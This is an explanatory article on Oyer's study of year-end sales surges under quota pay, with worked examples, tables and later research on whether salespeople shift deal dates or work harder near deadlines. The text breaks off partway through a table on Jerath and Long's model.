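# Oyer's study of sales quotas and fiscal-year ends, and its use as evidence for Goodhart's law

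## Why does a sales quota reward changing the date of a sale?

In "Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts," published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 1998, the economist Paul Oyer found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their fiscal years, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. This is what one would expect if salespeople and executives respond to pay that depends on yearly results. The finding matters to people who worry about rewarding proxies because some of the year-end sales may be purchases customers would have made anyway a few weeks later.

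A fiscal year is a firm's twelve-month accounting year, which doesn't have to end in December. A firm wants profitable business over many years, but when it pays a salesperson, it can only count this year's revenue. That revenue is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the firm wants. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a measure becomes less reliable once people earn rewards for moving it.

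Economists treat sales pay as a problem between a principal (the firm), which delegates a task, and an agent (the salesperson), who carries it out. In the classic model, which Gibbons (2001) takes as a starting point in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, the agent's action produces output that the principal owns. Sales depend on both effort and luck. The firm can observe sales but not effort, so it pays for sales.

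### How a quota plan pays

A quota is a sales target for a fixed period, on which part of a salesperson's pay depends. Quotas are close to universal in large companies: Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) cite a 1998 survey of Fortune 500 firms in which 95% used plans with one. The simplest plan that combines a quota with a commission is:

pay = salary + commission rate × sales + bonus (only if sales reach the quota)

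Real plans have more parts. In *Effort or timing*, Steenburgh (2008) describes a maker of office products that paid a bonus for each of the first three quarters, another for the full year, a base commission on all revenue, and a higher commission on revenue above the full-year quota. About half of a salesperson's pay was salary. The account managers, who sold the firm's basic products, had an average full-year quota of about $1.3 million.

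Suppose the quota is $1,000,000, the bonus for reaching it is $20,000 and the commission is 2%. Each dollar of sales earns the salesperson two cents, except the one that brings the total to $1,000,000, which earns $20,000.02. Economists call a plan like this a nonlinear contract because an extra dollar of sales earns more at some sales levels than at others.

The fiscal year is about to close, and one salesperson has $960,000 in sales. A customer plans to sign a $50,000 order next month. The salesperson can offer the customer 10% off for signing now.

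| | Deal closes next month | Deal closes now at 10% off |
|---|---|---|
| Price the customer pays | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| Salesperson's total for this year | $960,000 | $1,005,000 |
| Commission on the deal | $1,000 | $900 |
| Bonus for this year | $0 | $20,000 |
| What the firm keeps from the deal | $49,000 | $24,100 |

The salesperson gains $19,900 by offering the discount. The firm ends up $24,900 worse off, with no extra customer. Under the 2% commission alone, the discount would cost the salesperson $100, so they would have no reason to offer it and the deal would close next month as planned.

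The salesperson loses only two cents of each dollar taken off the price, so the firm cannot count on the discount staying small. The deal has to bring in only $40,000 to complete the quota, so at 20% off the salesperson still gains $19,800, while the firm's loss grows to $29,800. These figures leave out that the salesperson starts the new year without an order that would have counted towards the next quota. But that only somewhat lowers the chance of a future bonus, while the salesperson gets $20,000 now.

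Bringing a sale forward in this way is called pulling in. The same plan rewards salespeople with other sales totals for pushing out, which means delaying a sale to the next period. Suppose a colleague with $700,000 in sales has a $50,000 deal ready to sign this week. Signing now earns $1,000 in commission and leaves the bonus far out of reach. Signing next month earns the same commission and, if the deal counts towards next year's quota, also provides a head start. If that head start raises the chance of next year's bonus by ten percentage points, the delay is worth $2,000 on average. A colleague at $1,010,000 has the same incentive to delay, because this year's bonus is already safe and another $50,000 in sales would not increase it. In both cases the firm waits longer for its money, risks the customer changing their mind, and becomes more likely to pay a bonus next year for business it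 already had.

### When the commission rate climbs

Some firms use an accelerating commission, whose rate rises as sales in the period grow, instead of a bonus or alongside one. Kuhn and Yu (2025), in *Kinks as Goals*, describe stepped reward schemes as very common in workplaces. With an accelerating commission, the date of a sale can matter even without a bonus. Suppose the rate is 2% on sales up to $1,000,000 and 4% above that. A salesperson who has sold $1,010,000 this year has a reason to hurry a $50,000 deal due next month, when the new year begins. Closing it today at 10% off would earn $1,800 in commission, while closing it next year at full price would earn $1,000 if the salesperson expects to end that year below the threshold. By closing early, the salesperson gains $800 and the firm loses $5,800.

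So a salesperson who would delay a deal under the bonus plan pulls one in under the accelerating commission. Kishore and colleagues predict that, in general, salespeople who have met a quota are more likely to pull deals in if the firm pays commission on sales above the quota, and more likely to push them out if it pays a lump sum. When the commission rate rises with sales, a salesperson does best by bunching deals into one year, moving sales from a poor year to a good one. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a large software vendor cut prices to time their deals under this type of plan.

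A dealer's bonus can jump sharply when sales reach a threshold. *Threshold Incentives and the Sales Hockey Stick* (Sohoni, Bassamboo and colleagues, 2007) describes a scheme that Chrysler offered its dealers. A dealer who sold up to 75% of a monthly target received no additional cash. Above that, the payment was $150 per vehicle, rising to $250 at 100% of the target and $500 at 110%. If the rate applied to every vehicle sold that month, a dealer with a target of 100 cars would collect $27,250 for selling 109 and $55,000 for selling 110. The 110th car would therefore earn the dealer $27,750 on top of the ordinary margin, and that extra payment may well be more than the price of the car.

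### Price, timing and effort

Oyer names three things that salespeople and executives can adjust over the fiscal year: prices, the timing of customers' purchases, and their own effort. In the worked example, the salesperson changes the first two together, using a discount to persuade the customer to sign early. A salesperson can also change only one of them, by talking a friendly customer into signing a month early at full price, or by cutting the price to win an order that would otherwise have gone to a competitor. The price cut then brings the firm revenue it would not have had.

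Effort, unlike the other two, can create business. A salesperson who makes twice as many calls in the last month may find customers nobody would otherwise have found. *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (Oyer, 1995), a working-paper version of the study, interprets the results through a model in which all salespeople can vary their effort but only some can influence when their customers buy.

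Sales can surge at the deadline simply because salespeople work harder then, even if no order moves from one year to another. In the model in Chen's *Sales-Force Incentives and Inventory Management* (2000), each month's demand is the sum of a random shock and the salesperson's effort that month. The firm pays a salary plus a commission on annual sales above a quota. The salesperson dislikes effort, but only the year's total matters, so postponing work doesn't make it more unpleasant. By the last month, the salesperson knows how the earlier shocks turned out and can better judge whether more selling is worth the effort. The best plan is therefore to do no selling until the final month and then choose how much to do. Chen concedes that real salespeople cannot fit a year's work into one month, but Sohoni, Bassamboo and colleagues (2010), in *Threshold Incentives over Multiple Periods and the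 Sales Hockey Stick Phenomenon*, derive a late surge even when waiting has a drawback.

Writers on sales and operations use the name "hockey stick" for this pattern, in which sales stay flat for most of a period and rise sharply at its end. Chen wrote of the "so-called" hockey stick in 2000, which suggests that the name was already in use. Oyer does not use it in the abstract of the 1998 paper. The pattern matters to production planners because uneven demand leaves a factory with too much stock in some months and too little in others. Chen's remedy keeps the quota but removes the single deadline. Every month, the firm adds up sales over a moving window equal in length to the production lead time and pays a fixed bonus if the total reaches the target.

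Chen also lists reasons for a year-end surge that are unrelated to sales pay. Buyers may be more willing to spend once they know how much of their own budget is left, and holidays and other social patterns recur at particular times of year. A surge in a firm's sales is therefore weak evidence about pay until researchers account for these other causes. Pay plans also don't all run for a year. In a survey of 200 plans that Chen cites, 31% paid incentive earnings annually, 8% twice a year, 28% quarterly and 33% monthly.

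### Why firms use quotas anyway

Oyer (2000) offers one explanation for why quotas are popular despite these problems. *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing* shows that under certain assumptions the best pay plan is a single lump sum for meeting a quota. Limited liability means that pay has a floor, so the firm can withhold a bonus after a bad year but cannot fine the salesperson. Rent sharing means that the salesperson earns more than the minimum needed to keep them in the job, perhaps because the job calls for skills specific to it.

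Under these conditions, the firm wants to motivate effort with the lowest expected bonus cost. Suppose it can choose between two sales thresholds. A salesperson who works hard has a 50% chance of reaching the lower one, 10 percentage points more than without hard work. The same salesperson has a 20% chance of reaching the higher one, 8 points more than without hard work. To make hard work worth $1,000 to the salesperson, the firm must offer a bonus of $10,000 at the lower threshold, which costs it $5,000 on average, or $12,500 at the higher one, which costs $2,500 on average. The higher threshold motivates the same effort at half the expected cost because fewer people reach it by luck.

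Dai and Jerath (2016), in *Impact of Inventory on Quota-Bonus Contracts with Rent Sharing*, give a general rule for where a firm should place a sales reward. If G(x) is the probability that sales fall short of x, promising a dollar to anyone who reaches x costs the firm 1 − G(x) on average. When sales are the sum of what effort brings in and random noise, the incentive the dollar creates is proportional to g(x), the corresponding probability density. The firm should therefore put its entire reward at the sales level where the ratio g(x) / (1 − G(x)), known as the hazard rate, is highest. That level becomes the quota, with a bonus for reaching it and no commission on sales below or above it.

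This works only if the hazard rate rises and then falls. For many familiar distributions, including the uniform and the normal, it only rises. The firm would then keep raising the quota until nobody could meet it and the bonus motivated no one, so no quota is an equilibrium. Dai and Jerath recover the result for firms with limited stock. A firm that has sold out cannot observe how much more it might have sold, so it sets the quota at the stock level and pays the bonus for selling everything. Even with that extension, the theory shows when a quota can be the best plan but falls well short of explaining why nearly every large company has one. Steenburgh cites another reason, the argument that a challenging target leads people to pursue sales they would not otherwise attempt. Quotas also let a firm adjust for unequal territories. Among the account managers in Steenburgh's data, full-year quotas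 ranged from about $0.7 million at the tenth percentile to $1.9 million at the ninetieth.

A more serious limitation for the question of dates is that Oyer's theory of quotas covers only one period, as Sohoni and colleagues point out about several models in this literature. The salesperson therefore has no later month to move a deal into, and cannot look at the running total and adjust. Rasmusen (2007), in notes on a survey by Gibbons, writes that a simple step in pay can often do much better than linear pay, but that an agent who can see how the year is going will ease off if the bonus already looks easy to earn by October.

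Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, argued for linear pay using a model of an agent who acts repeatedly. The agent is equally averse to risk at any level of wealth and controls the average rate at which results accumulate, while small random shocks push the total up and down. The best contract is linear in the final totals, which in sales means a salary plus a constant commission rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this result partly to the agent's many options, which allow the agent to "undermine and exploit" complicated, nonlinear functions of the accounts. Under a constant two percent commission, a salesperson who has sold $960,000 earns the same two cents on the next dollar of sales as a colleague who has sold $700,000, whether the sale comes this month or next.

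Even under linear pay, a salesperson on a flat 2% commission bears only two cents of each dollar of discount, and so will cut prices too readily to win a doubtful order, whatever the date. Linear pay also has no floor, so in a bad enough year the salesperson could owe the firm money, which limited liability rules out. The two theories rest on different assumptions, and a real sales force fits neither exactly, because its members have a guaranteed salary and also adjust their selling to the date. Whether a quota helps such a firm depends on how much additional selling the bonus produces, compared with how many deals the salespeople can move to another date and how easily they can do it. Steenburgh argues that the additional selling had the larger effect at the office-products company.

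## What did Oyer measure, and what did he find?

A manufacturer whose fiscal year ends in December may sell a lot that month because of a quota deadline or because its customers always buy then. A researcher cannot tell which from the firm's own sales figures, since the deadline and the season coincide every year. The researcher also needs data from similar firms whose fiscal years end in other months.

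American firms' fiscal year-ends vary enough to make this possible. Fried and Sinha (2008), in *Clustered Disclosures by Competing Firms*, found that about 70% of the firms in a large database of company accounts ended their fiscal year in December. *The Choice of Fiscal Year and the Earnings–Return Relationship* (2019) describes wide variation within and between industries.

### Separating the deadline from the season

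Oyer used this variation among American manufacturers. The data run from 1985 to 1992, and the outcome is the revenue each firm reported.

Suppose two furniture makers each sell $100 million in an ordinary quarter. One firm's fiscal year ends in December and the other's in June. The season adds $10 million to both firms' sales from October to December and takes away $10 million from January to March. Each firm also sells $5 million more in the last quarter of its fiscal year and $5 million less in the first.

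| | December year-end | June year-end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $85m (first fiscal quarter) | $90m (third) | −$5m |
| April–June | $100m (second) | $105m (fourth) | −$5m |
| July–September | $100m (third) | $95m (first) | +$5m |
| October–December | $115m (fourth) | $110m (second) | +$5m |

The first firm's sales fall by $30 million between the last quarter of one year and the first quarter of the next, and someone who saw only that firm might blame the quota for the whole drop. The season changes both firms' sales by the same amount, so comparing them in the same months removes the seasonal effect and leaves only the differences that come from the fiscal year.

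A regression can make this comparison for many firms at once. In its simplest form, it splits sales into four parts:

sales = firm's usual level + calendar-quarter effect + fiscal-quarter effect + noise

The calendar-quarter effect is the same for every firm in a given calendar quarter, while the fiscal-quarter effect depends on where a firm is in its own fiscal year. The effect for the last fiscal quarter is how much more firms sell then than in the middle of their fiscal years, after allowing for the season. Whether this effect reflects pay depends largely on whether firms with different year-ends have the same seasonal pattern in sales.

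### How large the effect is

Steenburgh reproduces Oyer's estimates of the year-end rise and the fall that follows it for three industries:

| | Optical supplies | Computers | Office machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise at the end of the fiscal year | 6.2% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Fall at the start of the next | 4.1% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

If both percentages compare sales with an ordinary quarter, a computer maker that usually sells $100 million a quarter would sell $105.3 million in the last quarter of its fiscal year and $93.6 million in the following quarter. Steenburgh's table describes these changes as "due to bonus", a stronger claim than the data support, since Oyer did not observe any bonuses. The table also gives no standard errors, so it is hard to judge how much the industries really differ.

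In office machines, the year-end rise in sales and the fall that follows almost cancel out, as they would if salespeople had only pulled in orders from the following quarter. Steenburgh acknowledges that one might draw this conclusion, but argues from individual salespeople's records that effort matters more. Part of the disagreement is about the baseline, which is sales in the middle quarters. Many firms also pay quarterly bonuses, and if these raise mid-year sales, the baseline is too high, making the year-end rise look too small and the fall that follows look too large.

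In *The Fourth-Quarter Earnings Effect*, Binz and Kapons (2025) find a similar pattern in later and broader data. They study 528,745 quarterly reports from 1989 to 2023, excluding financial firms and utilities. They compare firms in the same narrow industry at the same time and control for lasting differences between firms. Sales in the fourth fiscal quarter exceed those in the first by 1.1% of a firm's total assets, or about 4.5% of an average quarter's sales. This is smaller than the gap in any of the three industries above.

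Sales are higher in the second quarter than in the first by 0.5% of assets, and in the third by 0.6%. Fourth-quarter sales are about as far above those of the middle two quarters as first-quarter sales are below them. If sales had grown steadily, they would have risen more evenly, with a clear increase between the second and third quarters.

### Prices and the role of salespeople

If salespeople offer discounts to meet yearly targets, prices should fall as the fiscal year closes. In the 1995 working paper, Oyer reports that average prices were substantially lower towards the end of the fiscal year in many industries. Because revenue is price times quantity, it grows by less than the quantity sold when prices fall. If revenue rises by 5% while prices fall by 2%, for example, the quantity sold must rise by about 7%.

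Lower prices also make it less likely that strong seasonal demand explains the whole surge, because a seller with eager customers has less reason to offer discounts. But some sellers cut prices in their busiest season, as shops often do before Christmas.

Oyer found that price changes could not explain all of the rise and fall in revenue. The rest may have come from the other two things a salesperson can adjust, effort and the timing of customers' purchases, or from causes unrelated to pay.

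Without records of anyone's pay plan, Oyer had to measure the role of salespeople indirectly, by comparing industries. The working paper shows that the revenue and price effects are correlated with the type of product, the method of distribution and the average turnover rate of salespeople. There are plausible reasons why each might matter:

- **Type of product:** A customer can more easily buy a machine a month early than a month's supply of fresh food.
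- **Method of distribution:** A salesperson who deals directly with the final customer may have more influence over when that customer signs.
- **Turnover:** Salespeople who expect to leave soon lose little by pulling in next year's orders, because a successor will have to meet next year's quota.

Turnover is the most informative of the three because there is no obvious reason for seasonal demand to depend on how often salespeople quit, whereas it could easily vary with the product or distribution method. But turnover is an industry-wide average, and industries that lose many salespeople may be unusual in other ways.

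### What a firm's total sales can hide

Oyer did not see any firm's pay contracts. He assumed that incentives came due at the end of the fiscal year. Steenburgh considers this assumption reasonable, but most plans in the survey Chen cites paid out more than once a year.

Oyer also had only firm-level sales, and Steenburgh points out that deals pulled into a fiscal year and deals pushed out of it can cancel each other in these totals. If ten salespeople each pull a $50,000 deal into December and eight colleagues each push a $50,000 deal to January, the firm's December sales rise by only $100,000, even though its salespeople have moved $900,000 of business from one year to another. A fiscal-year effect can therefore be small despite a lot of gaming, and a large effect may come from people working harder rather than from gaming.

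Oyer found a pattern consistent with gaming but did not observe anyone gaming a contract. Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, is similarly cautious, listing Oyer's working paper among several studies "consistent with" the prediction that, under a nonlinear contract, a worker's incentives change during the year as results accumulate.

### Could something other than pay explain the pattern?

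The most serious problem for Oyer's comparison is that firms choose when their fiscal years end. American accounting rules require an annual report but let each firm set the date. Fried and Sinha note that most retailers end their fiscal year in January, when inventory is low after Christmas. The video-recorder company TiVo moved its year-end from December 31 to January 31, partly to match seasonal demand. Fried and Sinha reviewed announcements by nearly a hundred firms that changed their year-end between 2003 and 2007. Apart from mergers and acquisitions, the most common reasons were a better fit with the firm's operating cycle or with other firms in its industry.

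These choices could produce Oyer's pattern without any quotas. For example, a lawnmower maker might sell most in spring and end its fiscal year in June, while a snowblower maker might sell most in autumn and end its fiscal year in December. A researcher who assumed all machinery makers had the same season would see both firms' sales peak at the end of the fiscal year and drop at the start of the next. Binz and Kapons interpret the high fourth-quarter sales in their data roughly this way, suggesting that firms tend to make their best quarter the last one. They warn that their estimates are not causal because firms choose their fiscal quarters.

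Firms with the same season can also have reasons to choose different year-ends. In Fried and Sinha's model, a firm learns about its own costs when it closes its books, and can learn more from a competitor's report. If the two firms' costs tend to move together, staggering the reports gives each firm new information at more points in the year. Oyer's comparison is much more convincing when year-ends differ for reasons like this.

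A stronger test would be to follow firms that change their fiscal year-end and check whether the surge in sales moves too. Binz and Kapons do this for earnings, and find that fourth-quarter earnings are still unusually low when they compare the same firm at the same time of year before and after the change. Repeating the test on manufacturers' sales would help to separate the effect of deadlines from that of seasons, though TiVo's example shows that firms may have seasonal reasons for changing their year-end.

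Customers' budgets could have a similar effect. If most customers spend what is left of their budgets in December, the calendar-quarter effect will capture the increase. But Fried and Sinha note that firms whose main customer is the government consider the government's fiscal year when choosing their own. If government agencies rush to spend before their year ends, a supplier with the same fiscal year will have a year-end surge in sales regardless of how it pays its salespeople.

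#### Executives and reported revenue

Executives can raise reported revenue without salespeople's help, for instance by shipping January's orders in late December or recording a sale too early. This could still be a response to incentives, since Oyer's explanation covers executives' pay as well as salespeople's. But if the extra revenue exists only in the accounts, no customer has bought anything earlier than planned.

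The fall in prices is evidence that early recording is not the whole explanation, because recording a sale early does not make it cheaper. Binz and Kapons also find that cash flow from operations is higher in the fourth quarter and working-capital accruals are lower. These accruals rise when a firm records sales before collecting the money, so one would expect them to be higher if early recording were the main cause of high fourth-quarter sales. However, firms may also try harder to collect unpaid bills before the year ends, which could hide some early recording.

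#### Customers who wait for discounts

Customers may learn that prices fall at the end of the fiscal year and delay their orders until then. If salespeople offer those discounts to meet quotas, pay is still part of the cause, but the extra orders come from earlier in the same year instead of from the next one. If the firm plans the discounts to attract customers willing to wait, quotas may play no part in the increase. Larkin found that planned discounting did not explain the price cuts at one software vendor, but Oyer's data can't show whether the same is true of manufacturers.

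If customers wait for year-end discounts, third-quarter sales should fall the most. A customer who is ready to buy in the third quarter can get a discount within a few months, while one who is ready in the first quarter must wait much longer. In the data from Binz and Kapons, third-quarter sales are slightly higher than second-quarter sales, and the first quarter is the weakest. That fits salespeople pulling in sales from the next year better than customers waiting, although a seasonal lull after the year-end would also produce a weak first quarter.

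### Do high year-end sales mean high profits?

Binz and Kapons find that earnings are lowest in the fourth quarter, when sales are highest. Average earnings were about −10% of total assets in each of the first three quarters and −15% in the fourth, which they calculate as a 46.9% drop. The averages are negative because some firms made very large losses, while the median firm was close to breaking even. Fourth-quarter earnings fell by 0.6% of assets among the largest 25% of firms, compared with 13.6% among the smallest 25%.

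One possible reason is that firms lose profit to year-end discounts. A discount reduces the revenue from a product but not the cost of making it, so costs grow faster than sales. The cost of goods sold was higher in the fourth quarter than in the first by 2.4% of assets, more than twice the increase in sales. Selling and administrative costs, which include sales commissions, were also higher, by 1.6% of assets.

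But discounts and commissions are probably not the main reason for the drop. Accounting estimates, such as allowances for customers who will not pay, lowered fourth-quarter earnings by 5.0% of assets compared with the first quarter, even as cash flow from operations rose. Binz and Kapons think weak accounting systems are at least partly responsible, because firms that do not track their costs well during the year have to correct the figures when they close the books. Consistent with this, the drop is larger in firms that employ relatively few people to monitor costs.

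Low fourth-quarter earnings are therefore poor evidence that the extra sales lose money, and high sales are not evidence of extra profit. Whether the extra sales are profitable depends on how much each customer paid, what the order cost to fill, and whether the customer would have bought in January anyway. A firm's quarterly accounts do not contain this information.

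## Do salespeople work harder near the deadline, or only move sales?

Oyer had data on firms' total sales but not their pay contracts, so he could not tell how much of the year-end rise came from extra effort and how much from orders that would have arrived the next fiscal year anyway. Later researchers obtained pay plans and sales records for individual salespeople or small teams.

Even these records don't settle the question if one looks only at the last month. As Steenburgh points out, the salespeople with a reason to pull orders in also have a reason to work harder, and those with a reason to push orders out also have a reason to ease off. The two explanations differ in what happens a month later:

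| Salesperson's position | If only effort changes | If only dates change |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach of the quota | Last month high, next month normal | Last month high, next month low |
| Quota already met or out of reach | Last month low, next month normal | Last month low, next month high |

Individual records show these groups separately, whereas in a firm's totals they can cancel out. The test is still imperfect. Salespeople who worked very hard in December may rest in January, and the drop in their sales then looks like shifting. The test also misses an order moved from March to December, because it leaves no gap in January.

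### Extra effort at an office-products firm

Steenburgh had 50,106 monthly records for 2,570 salespeople, covering 1999 to 2001. To account for customers' own buying habits, Steenburgh also used sales by independent dealers who resold the firm's machines. The dealers earned a flat commission, with a monthly bonus added in the last year, so they had no special reason to bunch sales at the end of a quarter.

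Steenburgh began with averages for whole sales forces. The first model included a year-end effect but left out the firm's quarterly bonuses, and its results looked like shifting alone. It put December sales about 20% above normal, an increase too uncertain to rule out chance, and January sales about 29% below. It also put an account manager's normal month at about $110,000, compared with $90,000 once the model allowed for quarterly bonuses. With that change, December was about 77% above normal and January about 31% below, so the January fall equals 41% of the December rise.

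Steenburgh then sorted salespeople by how much of the full-year quota they had sold by the end of November, and compared their December and January sales with a baseline that averaged about $70,800 a month:

| Share of quota sold by end of November | December | January |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | +$92,400 | −$9,600 |
| Eleven-twelfths or more | +$59,400 | −$11,300 |
| Eight- to eleven-twelfths | +$80,500 | −$10,800 |
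| Four- to eight-twelfths | +$49,000 | −$800 |
| Less than four-twelfths | +$22,600 | −$2,600 |
| Zero or below | −$25,800 | −$6,000 |

With each group weighted by its size, December sales were $62,000 above the baseline and January sales were $6,300 below it, so about 10% of the December increase came from January. The January figure is uncertain, but even a drop of $12,300, the low end of its 90% range, would be only a fifth of the increase. Steenburgh concludes that the bonuses mainly made people work harder.

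The account managers, who made up more than half of the sample, fit this conclusion less well. Those who had already met their quota sold $75,200 more than usual in December and $16,000 less in January. The standard deviation of the January estimate is only $4,600, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Among account managers just short of the quota, the January fall was 28% of the December rise. The overall estimate is an average across six sales forces, two of them with fewer than a hundred people, so it is less certain and can hide a clear pattern in the largest one. Salespeople at this firm probably shifted more sales than the 10% suggests, though still much less than the whole surge.

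"Effort" here also covers more than hours worked. Steenburgh observed revenue, so any December sale that does not reduce January sales counts as effort in the test, including one that a salesperson won from a competitor by cutting the price.

Steenburgh expected to find more shifting, because the machines were expensive and many customers were replacing old ones that still worked. Managers met salespeople at least monthly to review their prospects and might have noticed a delayed order, but they had no reason to stop anyone from closing one early. Steenburgh thinks customers are a more likely reason that there wasn't more shifting. The independent dealers' sales also peaked at the end of each quarter and year, which suggests that buyers had their own deadlines. A salesperson who tried to change the date of a purchase might have lost the sale.

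Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2013), in *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, studied 348 salespeople at what appears to be the same firm in the same years. The firm paid quarterly bonuses of $1,500, an annual bonus of $4,000, and a 1.5% commission, with a 3% rate on revenue above the annual quota. They modelled how salespeople weigh effort now against bonuses they may earn later, and estimated that bonuses raised the output of every type of salesperson. Quarterly bonuses helped weaker performers keep pace with the annual quota, and the 3% rate kept the best performers selling after they had met it. They also found no sign that sales moved between quarters. This support is only partly independent, because the two studies share an author and probably some data.

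### Discounts at a software vendor

Larkin estimated that salespeople at an enterprise software vendor cost it 6% to 8% of its revenue by cutting prices in quarters when the accelerating commission gave them a reason to close deals. The vendor paid roughly the same amount in commissions, so these price cuts about doubled the cost of its sales incentives.

About three-quarters of the vendor's sales closed on the last day of a quarter. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because customers know when quarters end and may hold out for a discount. The link between prices and each salesperson's own incentive is harder to explain by customers' timing, because customers are unlikely to know which commission rate a salesperson has reached.

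Larkin's figure covers the cost of mispriced deals but leaves out any extra selling that the accelerating commission encouraged. The vendor might have sold less under a flat rate. Judging whether the accelerating commission was worthwhile would require comparing its results with those of a different plan.

### Two firms that changed their plans

Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair studied a contact-lens maker that changed how it paid its salespeople. *Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents* (Daljord, Misra and Nair, 2012) describes the old plan, which paid a salary plus a quarterly commission on sales between a quota and a ceiling. A salesperson who was far below the quota or had reached the ceiling had little to gain that quarter from another sale. The firm also raised quotas for people who had sold well, so a good quarter made later quotas harder to meet.

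Misra and Nair had three years of data on more than 80 salespeople. Prices were fixed and the firm ran no extra promotions, so discounts could not have caused the swings in sales. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Your Sales Force Needs Smarter Incentives*, the researchers could accurately predict a person's sales for the rest of a quarter from how far the person was from the quota or ceiling. They used these patterns to estimate how burdensome each salesperson found effort, and simulated how the sales force would respond to other incentive plans.

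The firm introduced a new plan without quotas at the start of 2009. Rigoglioso (2011) reports that revenue rose by 9%, or about $1 million a month. Misra and Nair consider this a conservative estimate because a recession was holding sales down.

The result is strong evidence against this firm's old plan, but weaker evidence against quotas in general. Chung and colleagues blame the plan's ceiling, which discouraged the best salespeople, and its practice of raising quotas after good results. The plan at the firm they studied had neither feature. The 9% figure also does not measure how many orders salespeople had been moving to different dates. Nair told Rigoglioso that quotas can lead some salespeople to postpone sales and others to postpone effort. Either could have held back revenue under the old plan.

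Kishore and colleagues persuaded a division of a pharmaceutical company in an emerging economy to replace its quarterly bonus with a commission on sales above a quota. They set the new quotas so that a team that just reached its old quota would earn the same as before. For example, if the old plan paid $500 for reaching $100,000, the new one might pay 5% on everything above $90,000. Under the new plan, a team at $92,000 that would have given up on the bonus earns five cents on each extra dollar, and a team at $100,000 still has a reason to keep selling.

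The study covers 458 sales territories over three years. Sales productivity rose by about 24% after the switch to the new plan, with the largest gains among the weakest performers. The study compares the periods before and after the switch, in a market that had been growing by more than 10% a year, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers separated the plan's effect from that growth.

They also found that salespeople shifted the timing of sales, which had been hard to see at the office-products firm. They made sales earlier when they were near the quota and delayed them when they were unlikely to reach it. Both effects were stronger under the bonus plan. The salespeople sold to small pharmacies, and their relationship with the owner often affected when an order went through. They could also negotiate prices within a set range and offer longer credit.

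The drawback of the commission plan was that salespeople who had met their quota neglected unrewarded tasks more than they did under the bonus plan. One such task was visiting doctors to explain the firm's drugs, which encourages prescriptions but rarely produces an immediate, traceable sale. Salespeople on commission give up pay when they spend an afternoon with doctors, but those who have already secured a bonus don't. The 24% is therefore a short-term gain, and some of it may have come at the expense of later sales.

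### A surge with almost nothing to shift

Kuhn and Yu studied shops where they judged it essentially impossible to move sales between months. They used 34,863 daily sales totals from 103 menswear shops in China in 2016. Each shop had a team of two to seven people who served customers as they walked in. The staff could still affect how much customers bought, because they fetched most items from storage and helped with the fit.

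The whole team's pay depended on the shop's monthly sales. The target was the shop's sales in the same month of the previous year. When the team reached it, each member received a lump sum of about $19, or 3.5% of average monthly pay, and the commission rate rose to 1.5 times its starting level. The rate rose to 1.8 times its starting level at 130% of the target and to double at 160%, with no lump sum at either point.

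To measure the effect of these thresholds, Kuhn and Yu compared the last day of a month, when a threshold was within reach, with days when no threshold was at stake. Sales were higher on average when a team could still reach a threshold that day. Because teams had so little opportunity to move sales forward from the next month, the increase most likely came from effort.

Monthly totals also bunched at all three thresholds. Bunching is expected at the target, where the team collects a lump sum. It is surprising at the two higher thresholds, where the pay per sale rises. A team that reaches them has more reason to keep selling, so standard theory predicts unusually few totals near these points. Kuhn and Yu think the teams treated the thresholds as shared goals. The payslip labelled the four ranges "Standard", "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb", and team leaders often urged their colleagues on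 when the next threshold was close. People may therefore work harder near a deadline even when the extra pay is too small to explain the effort.

### Why do the results differ?

The type of plan explains some of the differences. Salespeople gain more from changing a sale's date when the sale would pay much more in one period than in another. An accelerating commission can create such a difference for every large deal. The pharmaceutical firm paid a single commission rate above a fairly low quota, so a sale usually paid about the same this quarter or next. But the office-products plan combined lump-sum bonuses with a commission rate that doubled at the quota, and Steenburgh still found little shifting.

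Salespeople gain more from shifting the date of a larger deal. Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, writes from experience in the industry that enterprise software can take years to sell. One such deal might lift a salesperson from the lowest commission rate to the highest, whereas one suit barely changes a shop's total. Yet salespeople also moved pharmacy orders, which are small. The buyer must also not mind the change of date. A pharmacy can stock up a week early, although the drugs' expiry dates limit how far ahead it can buy. The office-products customers may have had to buy when their own budgets allowed.

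How much gaming costs a firm probably depends most on whether its salespeople control the price. If a customer signs early at full price, the firm may pay an undeserved bonus, but it also gets its money sooner. The software vendor's large losses came from discounts, which the contact-lens salespeople could not offer.

Discounts can also be expensive when they move few orders. Suppose ten customers are likely to sign in December, and a salesperson offers all of them 10% off to make sure of the quota. If all ten would have signed in December anyway, January's sales do not fall and Steenburgh's test shows no shifting, but the firm has lost a tenth of its revenue from those orders. Steenburgh's and Larkin's findings could therefore both be true of the same firm. Because prices fall in Oyer's data, the same may be true of manufacturers generally.

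These explanations are tentative, because the firms also differ in product, customers and country. A better test would be to study a firm that took away its salespeople's power to discount but left their pay unchanged. If gaming is costly because salespeople control prices, most of the cost should disappear.

### Could late effort be part of the best plan?

The discussion so far assumes that steady effort is best. The marketing researchers Kinshuk Jerath and Fei Long dispute this, arguing that a firm may do best with a contract under which the salesperson waits. In their model, a salesperson works for two periods, the firm cannot observe effort, and pay cannot fall below a floor. The firm can reward every good result, or only the best possible result over both periods.

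An example shows how the second choice can be better. Each month, a salesperson has a 60% chance of making one sale with hard work and a 30% chance without it. Hard work is unpleasant, and the salesperson needs an extra $300 a month to make it worthwhile. A sale brings the firm $1,200. The salesperson will stay in the job only if their expected pay, after subtracting $300 for each month of hard work, is at least $90 more than the basic salary.

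| | No bonus | $1,000 for each sale | $1,000 only for a sale in both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the salesperson works hard | Never | Both months | Second month, if the first brought a sale |
| Expected sales, first month | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Expected sales, second month | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Expected pay above basic salary | $90 | $1,200 | $180 |
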